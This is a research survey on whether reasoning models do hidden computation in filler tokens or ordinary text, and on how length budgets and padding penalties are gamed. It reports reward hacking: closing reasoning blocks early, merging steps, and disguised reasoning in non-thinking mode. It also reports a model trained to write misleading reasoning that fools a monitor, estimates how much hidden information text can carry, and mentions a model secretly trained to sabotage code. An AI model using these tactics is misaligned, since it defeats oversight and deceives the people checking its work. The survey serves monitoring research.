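Even that result takes little computation. A product is odd exactly when both factors are odd, so the model can check their final digits without multiplying. The test shows that filler can help a model follow an instruction that leaves no trace until the answer appears, but not that filler lets a model plan something while it solves a demanding problem. Baherwani and colleagues don't claim that filler would get past a monitor in a realistic case of misbehavior. The instruction was also in the system prompt, so any monitor with access to the prompt could have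 read it.

### What happens at the filler positions

Accuracy figures can't show what a model does during the filler. Brauer and colleagues looked inside two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, on four tasks whose intermediate steps they knew. The models had to compute a sum such as Mozart's age at death plus 93, add two atomic numbers, give the last letter of a capital city's name, or solve a small system of equations.

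Filler tokens helped on all four tasks. DeepSeek V3's accuracy rose from 54% to about 72% on sums with one fact, from 61% to 70% on letters, and from 31% to 61% on equations. On sums with two facts, its net gain was only 3 points, and Kimi K2's was 8. A third open model, Qwen 3 480B, improved slightly on letters and not at all on sums.

To see where the gain came from, Brauer and colleagues used the logit lens. A transformer converts the internal state in its last layer into a prediction of the next token. The logit lens applies the same conversion to the states in earlier layers, which gives a rough idea of what information those states contain. On sums with two facts, the first fact showed up in the first few filler positions and the second in later ones. The sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer.

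When DeepSeek V3 got such a sum wrong, it had usually retrieved both facts but failed to add them. Work on single forward passes suggests that lack of depth is one cause of such failures. Brauer and colleagues cite an experiment by Biran and colleagues on questions that chain two facts. Copying a result from a late layer back into an early one, which filler tokens can't do, corrected up to 66% of the answers that the model had previously got wrong.

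In the equations task with 25 dots of filler, the intermediate values appeared in the same order across layers as when the model answered immediately, but spread over more positions. When the model wrote out its reasoning, each value appeared just before the model wrote it. As the theory of width and depth predicts, filler stretched out the ordinary single pass but did not turn it into a step-by-step derivation.

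A model may not use a value in its answer even if researchers can detect that value. A transformer's KV cache stores numbers for each position that later positions can read through attention. To test whether the model uses what is stored at the filler positions, Brauer and colleagues took pairs of questions that differed only in the fact involved, such as two people's ages at death, and copied the stored numbers at those positions from one question to the other. If the model does no useful computation during the filler, this should not change its answer.

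With 100 dots, the transplant moved the first question's answer from 96th to 11th place among the candidate answers in the second run, and the model gave that answer in 13% of pairs. On the equations task, the first question's answer moved from 236th to 15th place. The model changed its answer in 35% of pairs, but gave the first question's answer in only 6%. These results show that the contents of the filler positions influence the answer. However, the model often kept its answer, which suggests that it also computes what it needs elsewhere, probably at the position where it answers.

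Someone with access to the network's internals can try to read this information from the filler positions. Brauer and colleagues applied the logit lens at every layer and filler position, subtracted the average over many questions to remove anything not specific to the question, and added up the scores. They then gave the 50 highest-ranking tokens to another language model, which acted as a judge and recovered the intermediate values in 82% to 94% of cases. Without a judge, the correct value was among the top two tokens in 35% to 85% of cases. The judge did worse when they removed the true values from the list, so it was not simply guessing them from the type of question.

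The method needs no training and no list of correct answers, so it is more practical than a detector that needs training on known examples. But each intermediate value in these tasks corresponds to a word or a number, while an intention to deceive a user may not correspond to any one token. Reading the filler also requires access to the model's weights.

### Gains that don't come from working on the question

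Filler can improve a model's accuracy even when the model isn't using it for hidden reasoning. Baherwani and colleagues gave Qwen3-235B multiplication problems with no solved examples, and letting it count before answering raised its accuracy from 57.3% to 60.9%. Accuracy was still 60.7% when they blocked the counting tokens, which served as filler, from attending to any earlier text, including the question, so that the model could not work on the problem there.

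They suggest that the filler may change how the answer position distributes its attention, or that the change in position itself helps. If either explanation is right, a cap on output length would remove the gain along with the filler, but it would not improve monitoring, because the filler hid no reasoning.

Their other measurements on Qwen3-235B suggest the opposite for a different task, counting the variables in a piece of code. They trained a simple classifier to predict the correct answer from the model's internal states. The classifier was right up to 70% of the time with animal names as filler, compared with at most 57% without filler and 20% by chance. Information about the answer therefore builds up at the filler positions, although the model may not use it.

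The evidence that models use filler positions to compute the answer is therefore strongest for DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, where the transplants changed the answers. The evidence for Opus 4.5 is indirect because nobody outside Anthropic can inspect its internals, but filler did not help when placed before the question, which supports the same conclusion. For Qwen3-235B, the evidence varies by task.

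### Attempts to train the skill

If a little training made models much better at using filler, today's modest gains would be a poor guide to later models. Baherwani and colleagues trained Qwen3-235B with reinforcement learning. They let the model choose its filler from a list of sequences and told it in the prompt that it could encode reasoning in its choice and order of tokens. On multiplication, the model settled within about 30 training steps on NATO alphabet words, colors and fruits.

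The preference brought no lasting advantage. When tested on 10,000 multiplication problems after training, the model scored 73.2% without filler, 73.6% with random numbers supplied by the testers, and 73.3% with random numbers it wrote itself. Neither score with filler differs significantly from the score without it. Fine-tuning the model to imitate filler sequences from Opus 4.5 did not teach it to benefit from filler either. Baherwani and colleagues had expected this, because whatever makes filler useful to Opus 4.5 happens inside its network and is not recorded in the tokens the model was trained to imitate.

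Without filler tokens or solved examples, the model's accuracy on multiplication rose from 42.0% to 66.5% after training. Part of that increase may just reflect practice with the format, since ten solved examples had brought the model to about 70% before training.

This null result gives developers little reassurance. Qwen3-235B was among the models that gained least from counting. The reward acted only on the answer tokens, so training influenced the choice of filler only indirectly. The run was also tiny compared with the training that produces a leading reasoning model. Filler gains grew between 2023 and 2025 even though, as far as is publicly known, no one was trying to increase them.

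### Filler lengths beside realistic budgets

Models need little filler to benefit. Kimi K2.5, a reasoning model, solved 28.7% of the equations without filler, 39.2% after writing 25 dots itself, and 45.8% after counting to 25. Brauer and colleagues measured length in symbols, and a count from 1 to 25 is roughly 50 tokens. Kimi K2's best result on sums with two facts took 50 symbols, and the gains Baherwani and colleagues found took about 200 tokens.

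| Experiment | Amount of filler | Accuracy without and with filler |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5, equations, self-written dots | 25 symbols | 28.7% → 39.2% |
| Kimi K2, sums with two facts | 50 symbols | 27.3% → 35.6% |
| DeepSeek V3, sums with one fact | 100–500 symbols | 54% → about 72% |
| Opus 4.5, nested arithmetic | about 200 tokens | 45.8% → 57.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, chains of three facts | 300 counting tokens | 18% → 34% |

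Reasoning budgets usually run to thousands of tokens. If a task needs 5,000 tokens of visible reasoning, whoever sets the cap would have to estimate that number to within 1% to deny the model even 50 tokens of filler. A cap of 6,000 tokens would leave 1,000 tokens of slack, five times the filler that Opus 4.5 used in these tests. A total cap that allows normal reasoning is therefore far too coarse to remove the gains from filler measured so far.

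A looser cap doesn't seem to allow much more unmonitored computation. DeepSeek V3's accuracy on sums with one fact stayed at about 72% whether it had 100 filler symbols or 500, and Brauer and colleagues found that very long filler eventually reduced accuracy. On tasks like these, cutting the spare tokens from 10,000 to 1,000 would change nothing, and only cuts below the last one or two hundred would have an effect.

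The plateau may partly reflect the tasks. Adding two facts involves little parallel work, so a model may have no use for some of the positions available to it. A large search such as 3SUM could in theory use thousands of positions. The experiments included no such task, so they can't rule out that a cap in the thousands of tokens would restrict some hidden search.

This evidence supports a penalty on obvious padding more than a length budget. The penalty could apply to dots and counting at any length without reducing the visible reasoning. Developers would lose little by adopting it, since the models in these tests wrote filler at their testers' request.

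All of these experiments prevented the model from reasoning normally, which makes the effect of filler measurable. They compared answering after filler with answering immediately. A reasoning model in ordinary use already has thousands of positions in its chain of thought, and nobody has shown that adding dots to those would help. Baherwani and colleagues note that written reasoning helps far more than filler on the same problems, but they did not test whether natural reasoning text can also serve as filler. If it can, a model that is allowed to write out its reasoning already has all the spare positions it could use, and banning dots would not remove them.

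## Hidden work spread across ordinary-looking text

Banning filler tokens helps only if a model can't do the same hidden computation while writing ordinary prose. Prose gives a transformer as many positions to compute at as the same number of filler tokens, and nothing in the architecture requires the computation at those positions to be about the subject of the text.

Prose is also much harder to screen for padding than a string of dots, because no filter will flag a sensible paragraph just because the model might be computing something else while writing it.

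### Positions and wording

Ordinary text can support hidden work through its token positions or through information in its wording. If a model uses only the positions, any text of the same length would work equally well. The model gains width but no depth, as it does from dots.

Wording can restore the missing depth if the model uses its choice of words as a code for intermediate results. Brown-Cohen and colleagues multiply their depth formula for a transformer by the number of reasoning tokens, *T*ᵣ, if people can't read the reasoning text:

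*L* × *T*ᵣ (log *T* + log *D*).

In a model with 62 layers, 500 tokens of encoded reasoning would allow up to 31,000 consecutive layers of computation instead of 62. A cap on output length would lower that maximum in proportion to the number of encoded tokens it removed.

In *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard*, Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel (2026) trained models to encode reasoning in innocuous text. They found this possible but much harder to teach than passing on a hidden message. Encoded reasoning requires the model to read its earlier values back and compute the next one from them, whereas a message only has to be written. When models failed, they typically got the first few values right and the rest no better than chance. Schulz and colleagues infer that the models had worked out those first values internally and then written them down. Nobody has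 yet observed encoded reasoning of this kind in a production model.

### Two questions in one reply

A model's internal activity can represent something its text never mentions. According to Axios' *Anthropic says Claude has carved out its own space to ponder* (2026), Anthropic told Claude to think about the Golden Gate Bridge while copying an unrelated sentence. "Bridge" and "California" both appeared in what the company calls the J-space, a part of Claude's internal activity that researchers can translate into words. When Claude gets a math problem with several steps, Anthropic finds the intermediate steps there too, in the right order. But solving a problem while writing an unrelated sentence takes far more computation than keeping a concept active.

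Baherwani and colleagues tried to train a model to do the harder thing. They gave Qwen3-235B two grade-school math problems in one prompt. The model wrote a first stretch of reasoning, *r*₁, for question 1 and a second, *r*₂, for question 2, then answered both. Its reward depended only on question 2:

reward = (1 if answer 2 is correct, otherwise 0) − |*r*₂| / (|*r*₁| + |*r*₂|),

where the bars mean length. The penalty is the share of the reasoning text that the model spends on question 2. Baherwani and colleagues hoped that this would push work on question 2 into the text about question 1. A monitor watched for open discussion of question 2 in the first trace.

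The model found an easier way to raise its reward, which was to write at great length about question 1. This lowered question 2's share of the text without shortening the reasoning about it. To check whether the longer first trace helped with question 2, the researchers deleted it, and accuracy on question 2 did not fall. Deleting the second trace did lower accuracy, so the work on question 2 was still in the second trace.

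The arithmetic of a share explains why. Suppose that each trace starts at 100 tokens.

| Length of first trace | Length of second trace | Share spent on question 2 | Reward if correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 100 | 11 | 10% | 0.90 |
| 900 | 100 | 10% | 0.90 |
| 9,900 | 100 | 1% | 0.99 |

Cutting the second trace to 11 tokens risks a wrong answer, which would lose a full point. Adding 800 tokens to the first trace earns the same reward with no risk. The penalty therefore produced more text and more forward passes, although a length budget is meant to reduce both. Penalizing every token would have removed this incentive, because each token added to the first trace would also have lowered the reward.

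In another run, the reward had no length term. GPT-4o rated how much the first trace dealt with question 2, and a higher rating slightly lowered the reward. The model wrote an almost empty first trace and answered 96.5% of the second questions correctly. Deleting that trace lowered accuracy to 94.4%, but putting a single random token in its place restored accuracy completely. The model needed some text there as a cue, whatever its content, so the drop isn't evidence of hidden work.

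Qwen3-235B did not learn to hide work on one problem in its reasoning about another, but it had easier ways to earn the reward, so these results don't rule out that it could learn to. Once lengthening the first trace had brought the penalty close to zero, the model had little incentive to find a harder strategy. The problems were also easy, and the model could still reason openly about question 2, so it had little need for extra positions. A model that gains more from filler, such as Claude Opus 4.5, might behave differently on harder problems.

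Baherwani and colleagues did get a weaker form of concealment from the same model in a run with one question. They rewarded it for answering correctly while its reasoning misled a second model. It learned to write reasoning that ended in a wrong conclusion or expressed doubt, and to ignore that part when it answered. A monitor that took this reasoning at face value would misjudge what the model was about to do, even though the text contained no hidden calculation.

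### Text written after the answer is settled

Some reasoning text contributes little to the answer that follows it. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared what a reader could learn from a model's text with what the model's internal state already contained. They tested two large open reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, on four-option multiple-choice questions.

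Three methods predicted the model's final answer at each point in the reasoning. A probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal states, predicted the answer from those states. Forced answering cut the text off and made the model choose immediately. A monitor read the text so far and either named the option the model had settled on or reported that it hadn't yet indicated one.

On MMLU-Redux, a set of questions that mostly require recall, the probe and forced answering were highly accurate from the start, while the monitor caught up only later. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three started near chance and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues summarize the difference as the gap between how steeply the probe's and the monitor's accuracy rise through the text. A gap of zero means that they improve at the same pace, so the text keeps up with the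 model's internal answer.

| Model | Gap on MMLU-Redux | Gap on GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.435 | 0.227 |

The effect of difficulty is very clear for DeepSeek-R1 and weaker for GPT-OSS, whose text lagged somewhat even on the hard questions. In 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 responses on MMLU-Redux (41%), the probe assigned at least 90% probability to the model's final answer at every step. One of these questions asked what "New World Order" meant. The model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's prediction stayed the same.

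The model's capability matters as well as the question's difficulty. Among DeepSeek-R1 and its smaller relatives, the probe could generally read the answer earlier in larger models. A stronger model may therefore only appear to reason through a question that a weaker model needs to work out.

Later text can still be part of the reasoning. Reconsiderations, sudden realizations and backtracking appeared about twice as often per step in responses where the probe's confidence was not consistently high as in those where it was. On a question about Python, the model first favored an answer based on an older version of the language, and the probe's prediction changed at about the point where the version difference came up in the text. A model may also keep writing to check a likely answer, which is useful even when the answer stays the same.

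These findings are fairly encouraging for length budgets. When Boppana and colleagues stopped DeepSeek-R1 once the probe reached 95% confidence on MMLU-Redux, the model used 68% fewer tokens and kept 97% of its original performance. On GPQA-Diamond, stopping at 80% confidence halved the tokens and also kept 97% of performance. Much of the text on easy questions could therefore be cut with little loss of performance, though nobody has shown that the models use it for hidden work.

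With AI agents, the early conclusion may be a decision to act. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) used a probe to predict whether reasoning models would call a tool, such as a search function. In some cases the probe could detect the decision before the model had written a single reasoning token. When the researchers altered the internal state that represented the decision, the model's behavior flipped in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and benchmark, and the model often rationalized the new choice in its CoT. If a model reaches a decision while reading the prompt, a cap on output can only shorten the justification, not restrict the computation behind the decision.

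### How much information wording can carry

A cap limits the total information that a model can hide in its choice of words. As *Tools Need Not Speak in Text* (2026) sets out, *n* tokens from a vocabulary of *V* entries can carry at most

*n* log₂ *V* bits.

A token from a vocabulary of 151,936 entries, the size in one of the models that Brown-Cohen and colleagues analyzed, can carry at most 17.2 bits. Halving the number of tokens halves the maximum total.

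A model could reach this ceiling only by treating all tokens as equally likely, which would produce gibberish. Grammar and subject matter determine most of an ordinary sentence, and entropy measures how much choice remains. Roger and Greenblatt (2023), in *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*, calculated the entropy of general-purpose answers by Llama 2 7B Chat. The answers averaged 783 bits and 1,274 characters, so each character left about

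783 / 1,274 ≈ 0.61 bits

of choice. At roughly four characters per token, that is about 2.5 bits per token. If a model's text is to remain statistically indistinguishable from what it would normally write, the hidden information can't exceed this amount.

Under a cap of 500 tokens, or about 2,000 characters, wording could therefore carry at most about 1,200 bits. That is still a lot for a hidden calculation, since it could in principle record around 120 numbers from 0 to 999 at 10 bits each. The real figure is probably far lower, because the estimate counts every choice in the text, including those the visible task needs. The entropy also varies with the model and the kind of text.

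Paraphrasing the text reduces its capacity for hidden information much more than a moderate length cap does. Roger and Greenblatt hid messages in text and had a weaker model paraphrase it. Under the best conditions, no more than about 3 bits per kilobyte survived.

| Cap | Any sequence of tokens | Ordinary-looking text | After paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 tokens | 8,600 bits | 1,200 bits | 6 bits |
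| 5,000 tokens | 86,000 bits | 12,000 bits | 60 bits |
| 50,000 tokens | 860,000 bits | 120,000 bits | 600 bits |

Six bits can't hold a three-digit number. Without paraphrasing, a cap would have to be two or three tokens to reduce capacity as much. The two measures combine well because total capacity is bits per token times tokens, and each measure lowers one factor. However, the figures in the last column come from the hiding methods that Roger and Greenblatt built in 2023 and are not a proven maximum. A stronger model might find methods that survive rewording better.

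The capacity argument applies only to information encoded in the wording. A model that uses its text only for the extra token positions can store far more information in its internal states, which later positions access through attention.

### Testing whether the text carries the work

Researchers can test what a piece of reasoning contributes by altering it and checking whether the answer changes. Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026) built a set of tests on this idea in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*. They first record the probability a model assigns to its answer after its own chain of thought (CoT). Then they remove the CoT, paraphrase it, or replace it with reasoning of the same length about an unrelated task, and measure the probability of the same answer again. Each kind of reasoning should produce a different pattern of changes in that probability.

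| How the model uses its text | Text removed | Text paraphrased | Text replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary written reasoning | Probability falls | Little change | Probability falls |
| Positions only | Probability falls | Little change | Little change |
| Information encoded in wording | Probability falls | Probability falls | Probability falls |
| Answer already settled | Little change | No firm prediction | No firm prediction |

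For removal and replacement, the score is

(log *p*₀ − log *p*₁) / −(log *p*₀ + log *p*₁),

where *p*₀ is the original probability and *p*₁ the probability after the change. A score near 1 means that the text matters a great deal, and a score near 0 means that it hardly matters. A fall from 90% to 10% scores 0.91, but a fall from 99% to 95% still scores 0.67, so anyone using the test should look at the probabilities themselves too.

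Liu and colleagues checked the tests on models they trained to show each pattern. To get a model that used only positions, they fine-tuned the open model OLMo-3-7B-Think on correct answers that followed reasoning about a different task. For example, they paired a question about a string of ones and zeros with reasoning about calendar dates. This model could write off-topic reasoning and still answer correctly, although the researchers found it hard to train this behavior while keeping accuracy high. The replacement test detected this model, the paraphrase test detected the one with encoded text, and the removal test detected the one that already had its answer. The signals appeared at different stages of training, and on one task the paraphrase signal faded as training continued.

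Forced answering is a milder form of removal that keeps all the text before a cut. It shows how much of the text the model needs to answer, but not whether that text helped through its content or only through its positions. Cutting a response short also puts the model in an unfamiliar situation, and it may fail to answer for that reason alone. Boppana and colleagues suspect this happened with their smaller models. Complete removal has the same weakness, which made an almost empty trace look useful in an experiment by Baherwani and colleagues until they tried a random token.

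Replacing the model's text with other text of the same length partly avoids this problem. This test works best when all of the original text is off topic. If a model reasons openly about a hard problem and also uses the same positions for something else, replacing the text removes the open reasoning and the answer fails. Ordinary reasoning would fail in the same way, so the test doesn't detect the second use.

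Paraphrasing can't detect hidden computation that uses only token positions. It can also leave encoded information intact if that information is in the text's meaning rather than its wording. Roger and Greenblatt give the example of a model that illustrates an abstract idea. A weaker paraphraser can reword the illustration but may not be able to replace it with a different one. They call such cases "high entropy major choices". Their method also requires a paraphraser too weak to read and preserve the hidden information, and this weakness lowers the quality of some answers.

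Comparing accuracy with and without reasoning text is a simple check on all of these tests. If a model does no better with the text than when it answers immediately, it doesn't need the text to reach its answer. A gain is harder to interpret, because extra positions alone can improve accuracy on problems that allow parallel computation. Schulz and colleagues therefore included a task that, under standard conjectures, a transformer can't solve at every length without writing down intermediate states. They also corrupted a single value in the text to see whether the error carried through to the answer, which would show that the model was using the text to compute it.

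All these methods measure the effect on an answer the tester has already chosen to check. A model could, for instance, use spare positions to work out whether it is being watched, and its math answers would stay the same under every alteration. Detecting that would require testing a behavior that the hidden computation affects or looking inside the network. Axios reports that Anthropic looked inside a model that had been secretly trained to sabotage code. Words such as "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" appeared in its J-space at the start of ordinary coding responses.

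## How budgets and padding penalties are imposed, and how they are gamed

Developers limit output with hard caps, budgets stated in the prompt, effort settings, length penalties in training, and penalties for padding. These methods differ in what they count and what enforces the limit, and these differences largely determine how a model can get around each one.

### Limits set when the model is used

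Under a hard cap, the software that runs the model counts tokens as the model writes them and stops the output at the limit. Nothing the model writes can extend the limit. The output sometimes ends in the middle of a calculation or before the answer. A model that doesn't know about the cap can't plan for it, so if it opens with 500 tokens of filler, it may run out of tokens before it finishes the useful part.

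According to Anthropic's developer guide *extended thinking*, a request to a Claude model can set two caps, one on the whole output and a smaller one on the reasoning. The reasoning cap applies to the full reasoning, not the summary that users see. Claude may not use the full allowance, especially when the cap is above 32,000 tokens. But when Claude reasons between tool calls, it can exceed the reasoning cap, and the only remaining limit is the context window, the most text the model can handle at once (200,000 tokens in the guide). Anthropic has since deprecated the reasoning cap for Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 and recommends an effort setting instead.

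A budget stated in the prompt relies on the model to limit itself, and asking for brevity can have little effect. Wu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Token Length*, tried two such instructions on small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. On 30 competition math problems, the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 14,839 tokens with no instruction, 13,507 when told to "be concise", and 13,490 when told to use at most five words per step. The 1.5-billion-parameter model wrote more when told to be concise, 16,654 tokens instead of 14,783, although on grade-school problems the same instruction cut its answers from 1,157 tokens to 419. Current leading models probably follow such instructions better.

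Training can make a model adhere more closely to a stated budget. In *Efficient Reasoning on the Edge*, Bondarenko, Hehn and colleagues (2026) wrote limits of 1,000, 3,000, 4,000 or 6,000 tokens into their training prompts and lowered the reward for answers that exceeded them.

Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a limit on the total work in an agentic loop, in which a model repeatedly reasons, calls a tool and reads the result. As the model approaches the limit, it can summarize its findings or report its progress, whereas a hard cap might cut it off in the middle of an action. The model has to take the remaining budget into account to do this, so the limit also relies partly on the model's cooperation.

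Effort settings don't specify a number of tokens. Anthropic describes its setting as a control on how many tokens Claude spends on a response. Raschka (2026), in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, counts roughly five or six settings for each of the three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

*Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) pairs prompts for short, moderate and long answers with different length thresholds during training. Under the short prompt, a correct answer incurs a penalty if it exceeds a quarter of the maximum length. Under the moderate prompt the threshold is half the maximum, and under the long prompt there is no threshold. After training, the prompt alone should produce the desired length.

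Models learn to typically write fewer tokens at a low effort setting of this kind, but the setting doesn't prevent them from writing 10,000. Limiting the maximum amount of hidden work, rather than just the average, still requires a hard cap.

### Length penalties in training

Most of the length penalties below work with a training algorithm called GRPO, in which the model writes a group of answers to the same question and the algorithm compares their rewards:

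advantage of answer *i* = (*rᵢ* − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Only differences within the group matter, which limits what these penalties can remove.

The additive form subtracts a price for length from the reward for accuracy:

*R* = *R*(accuracy) − *λ* · *R*(budget),

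where *R*(budget) grows with length and *λ* sets how much length costs. If both terms run from 0 to 1 and *λ* is greater than 1, a very short wrong answer scores better than the longest correct one, so a strong penalty can teach a model to give up.

Some designs penalize an answer's length relative to the rest of its group, because harder questions need longer answers. *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (2025) penalizes a correct answer according to how many standard deviations its length is above the mean for correct answers. *ERR+* (2026) uses the mean of the whole group and compresses the result into the range from −1 to 1, so that one very long answer doesn't obscure the differences between the others. It gives short wrong answers no bonus.

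The multiplicative form is stricter about accuracy:

*R* = *R*(accuracy) × *R*(budget).

Bondarenko and colleagues use a soft barrier around the budget *B* stated in the prompt. *R*(budget) is 1 up to (1 − *m*)*B* tokens and falls linearly to 0 at (1 + *m*)*B*, where *m* sets the width of the slope. A correct answer that runs slightly over budget therefore loses only part of the reward. A wrong answer scores zero, however short it is.

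Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *HMPO*, replace the stated budget with the median length *b* of the correct answers in the group. A correct answer of *n* tokens earns

min(1, cos(π*n* / 2*b*) + 0.8) if *n* < *b*, and 0 otherwise.

The reward multiplies the accuracy and length terms because adding them would still give a correct but long-winded answer full credit for accuracy. The drawback is that a correct answer longer than the median receives no more reward than a wrong one.

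A developer can also turn a hard cap into a reward. *SIRI* (2025) gives a reward of 1 if the correct answer appears within the first *L* tokens and 0 otherwise. This works only if some answers in a group succeed within the limit and others don't.

Cutting answers off at a length limit during training can produce the kind of output the limit is meant to remove. In *Reinforcement Learning for Chain of Thought Compression with One-Domain-to-All Generalization*, Li, Duo and colleagues (2026) applied such a limit to problems the model had already mastered. Training became unstable, answers grew longer on average, and many contained meaningless repeated text.

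The method Li and colleagues settled on adds a condition about correctness. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, write it compactly as

*r* = *c* − *g* · clip((*ℓ* − median) / (max − median)),

where *c* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, *ℓ* is the answer's length, and the median and maximum are those of the group. The clip function keeps the penalty between 0 and 1. The gate *g* is 1 if every answer in the group is correct and 0 otherwise.

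The gate prevents a model from getting a better score by failing quickly, and it delays the pressure for brevity until the model can solve the problem reliably. With this penalty, Li and colleagues cut response lengths by 20% to 40% at comparable accuracy. However, the gate also removes the length penalty from any problem the model sometimes gets wrong. Extra computation is most useful on those problems, so padding may benefit the model most there.

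### Padding that every answer shares

Suppose a model gives four correct answers to one question, with lengths of 400, 600, 800 and 1,600 tokens. The median is 700 and the gate is open. The two shorter answers lie below the median and lose nothing. The 800-token answer loses

(800 − 700) / (1,600 − 700) = 100 / 900 ≈ 0.11,

and the 1,600-token answer loses 900 / 900 = 1. The four rewards are 1, 1, 0.89 and 0.

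If each answer gains 300 tokens of padding, the lengths become 700, 900, 1,100 and 1,900, and the median rises to 1,000. The third answer still loses 100 / 900 ≈ 0.11 and the fourth still loses 1, because the penalty depends only on differences between lengths. This update therefore does not push the model to remove padding that all the samples share.

The formulas in *ERR+* and *Towards Flash Thinking* also fail to penalize padding that adds the same number of tokens to every response, because adding a constant to every length changes neither the distances from the mean nor the standard deviation. Even a fixed penalty per token fails in this way under GRPO. The 300 tokens lower all four rewards equally, and GRPO then subtracts the mean reward, which cancels the reduction.

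A fixed budget behaves differently. The table compares the group penalty with HMPO and with a soft barrier at 1,000 tokens. The barrier uses an illustrative *m* of 0.2, so its reward falls from 1 at 800 tokens to 0 at 1,200.

| Length before and after padding | Gated group penalty | HMPO | Soft barrier at 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 → 700 | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| 600 → 900 | 1 → 1 | 1 → 0.96 | 1 → 0.75 |
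| 800 → 1,100 | 0.89 → 0.89 | 0 → 0 | 1 → 0.25 |
| 1,600 → 1,900 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |

The soft barrier removes much of the reward for two padded answers, while HMPO barely penalizes them. But the barrier works only because its 1,000-token budget happens to be close to what the question needs. With a budget of 3,000 tokens, all eight lengths in the table would earn the full reward. A developer who sets a fixed budget has to estimate how many visible tokens each question needs, which the group penalties were designed to avoid.

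The group penalty can still remove padding unless the model adds it consistently to every sample. Without its 300 tokens of padding, the 1,100-token answer would have fallen below the new median of 850, and its penalty would have dropped from 0.11 to zero. Training would then favor answers without the padding.

Some answers can also be padded individually without increasing their penalty. In the original group, the 400-token answer could add 300 tokens and still be below the median, which would rise to 750. The longest answer already receives the maximum penalty, so it could grow to 5,000 tokens without being penalized more in that update.

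### How models have gamed length penalties

The simplest way for a model to avoid a penalty is to move text to where the penalty doesn't apply. Reasoning models separate their reasoning from the final answer with special tokens, and Bondarenko and colleagues at first penalized only the reasoning block. Early in training, the model learned to close the block immediately and reason at length in the answer. Counting the whole response stopped this, and Li and colleagues count the whole response for the same reason.

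Hybrid models have a similar loophole. They choose between a thinking mode and a non-thinking mode, and training gives a higher reward for a correct answer without thinking. In several of these systems, the software treats a response as non-thinking if its first token is the end-of-reasoning marker. A model can therefore write that marker first, reason as usual, and still receive the higher reward.

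*Thinking-Based Non-Thinking* (Gan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model called AutoThink can still reason at length in its non-thinking mode. On competition problems, its answers averaged 10,845 tokens in non-thinking mode and 11,976 in thinking mode. One non-thinking answer contained "Wait" and "Alternatively", typical signs of a model reconsidering its work, and a second marker for the end of reasoning.

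Earlier researchers had tried a uniform token limit on the non-thinking mode. It worked poorly because a hard question may need a longer answer without reasoning than an easy question needs with it. Gan and colleagues set a separate limit for each question, equal to twice the average length of the text after the reasoning in the model's thinking-mode responses to that question. A non-thinking answer within the limit earned a reward of 2 if correct and −1 if wrong, and any answer over the limit earned −2. Disguised reasoning then appeared in fewer than 10% of the non-thinking answers on every test set.

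A model can also stop writing out its reasoning. ShorterBetter treats the length of the shortest correct answer in the group as ideal. When Wu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with this method, its output kept shrinking even after 600 steps, until the reasoning block held 0 tokens. Accuracy held up for about the first 200 steps and then declined. The penalty removed any padding, but it also left a monitor with no reasoning to read.

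A worse version of this collapse can occur when a model isn't penalized for giving up. In *ExpThink* (2026), the model produced near-trivial outputs when one setting of its reward was zero. The paper attributes this to the lack of a penalty for short wrong answers, which left the model no incentive to reason. When the setting was 0.5, the model's answers shrank smoothly from about 7,300 tokens to 2,600 over 364 training steps while its accuracy rose. Zheng and colleagues also give wrong answers zero reward and report no such collapse, so the outcome must depend on the rest of the reward too.

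Changing the unit of measurement changes the exploit. Wu and colleagues penalized the number of reasoning steps instead of tokens, and counted each paragraph as a step. If the shortest correct answer in the group has *S\** paragraphs, a correct answer with *S* paragraphs receives

1 − 0.01 (*S* − *S\**).

The model first removed superfluous steps, as intended. Later it merged several steps into one long paragraph, so the number of paragraphs fell while the total length stayed the same. With a penalty ten times as large, it started merging much sooner. Wu and colleagues therefore end training once the outputs stop getting shorter.

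Paragraph count was only a rough measure of steps to begin with. Across 2,000 responses, its correlation with the number of steps counted by another model was 0.661. A penalty based on one part's share of the text is just as easy to game. Qwen3-235B lengthened one stretch of reasoning to make another look small by comparison.

Most of these experiments used small open models on math problems. The exploits were also easy to see, because anyone who reads the output will notice an empty reasoning block or a 10,000-token answer in non-thinking mode. A model that kept its useful padding and shortened everything else would earn the same reward less obviously.

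### Penalties aimed at padding

A padding penalty requires a definition of padding that software or another model can check. The simplest definitions describe the appearance of the text.

*Chart-RVR* (Sinha, Frunza and colleagues, 2025) trained small models to answer questions about charts and rewarded them for reasoning of 150 to 400 tokens. Some models padded their reasoning with line breaks or repeated the same step several times. Sinha and colleagues then gave zero reward to text with more than five line breaks in a row. They also gave half the length reward starting at 100 tokens, so that the models would lengthen their reasoning gradually.

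The rule takes almost no compute to run and rarely affects useful text. But it is very narrow, and a model could evade it by putting a dot after every fifth line break. A developer can extend the list to dots, counting and other known fillers, but each addition covers only a pattern that someone has already thought of.

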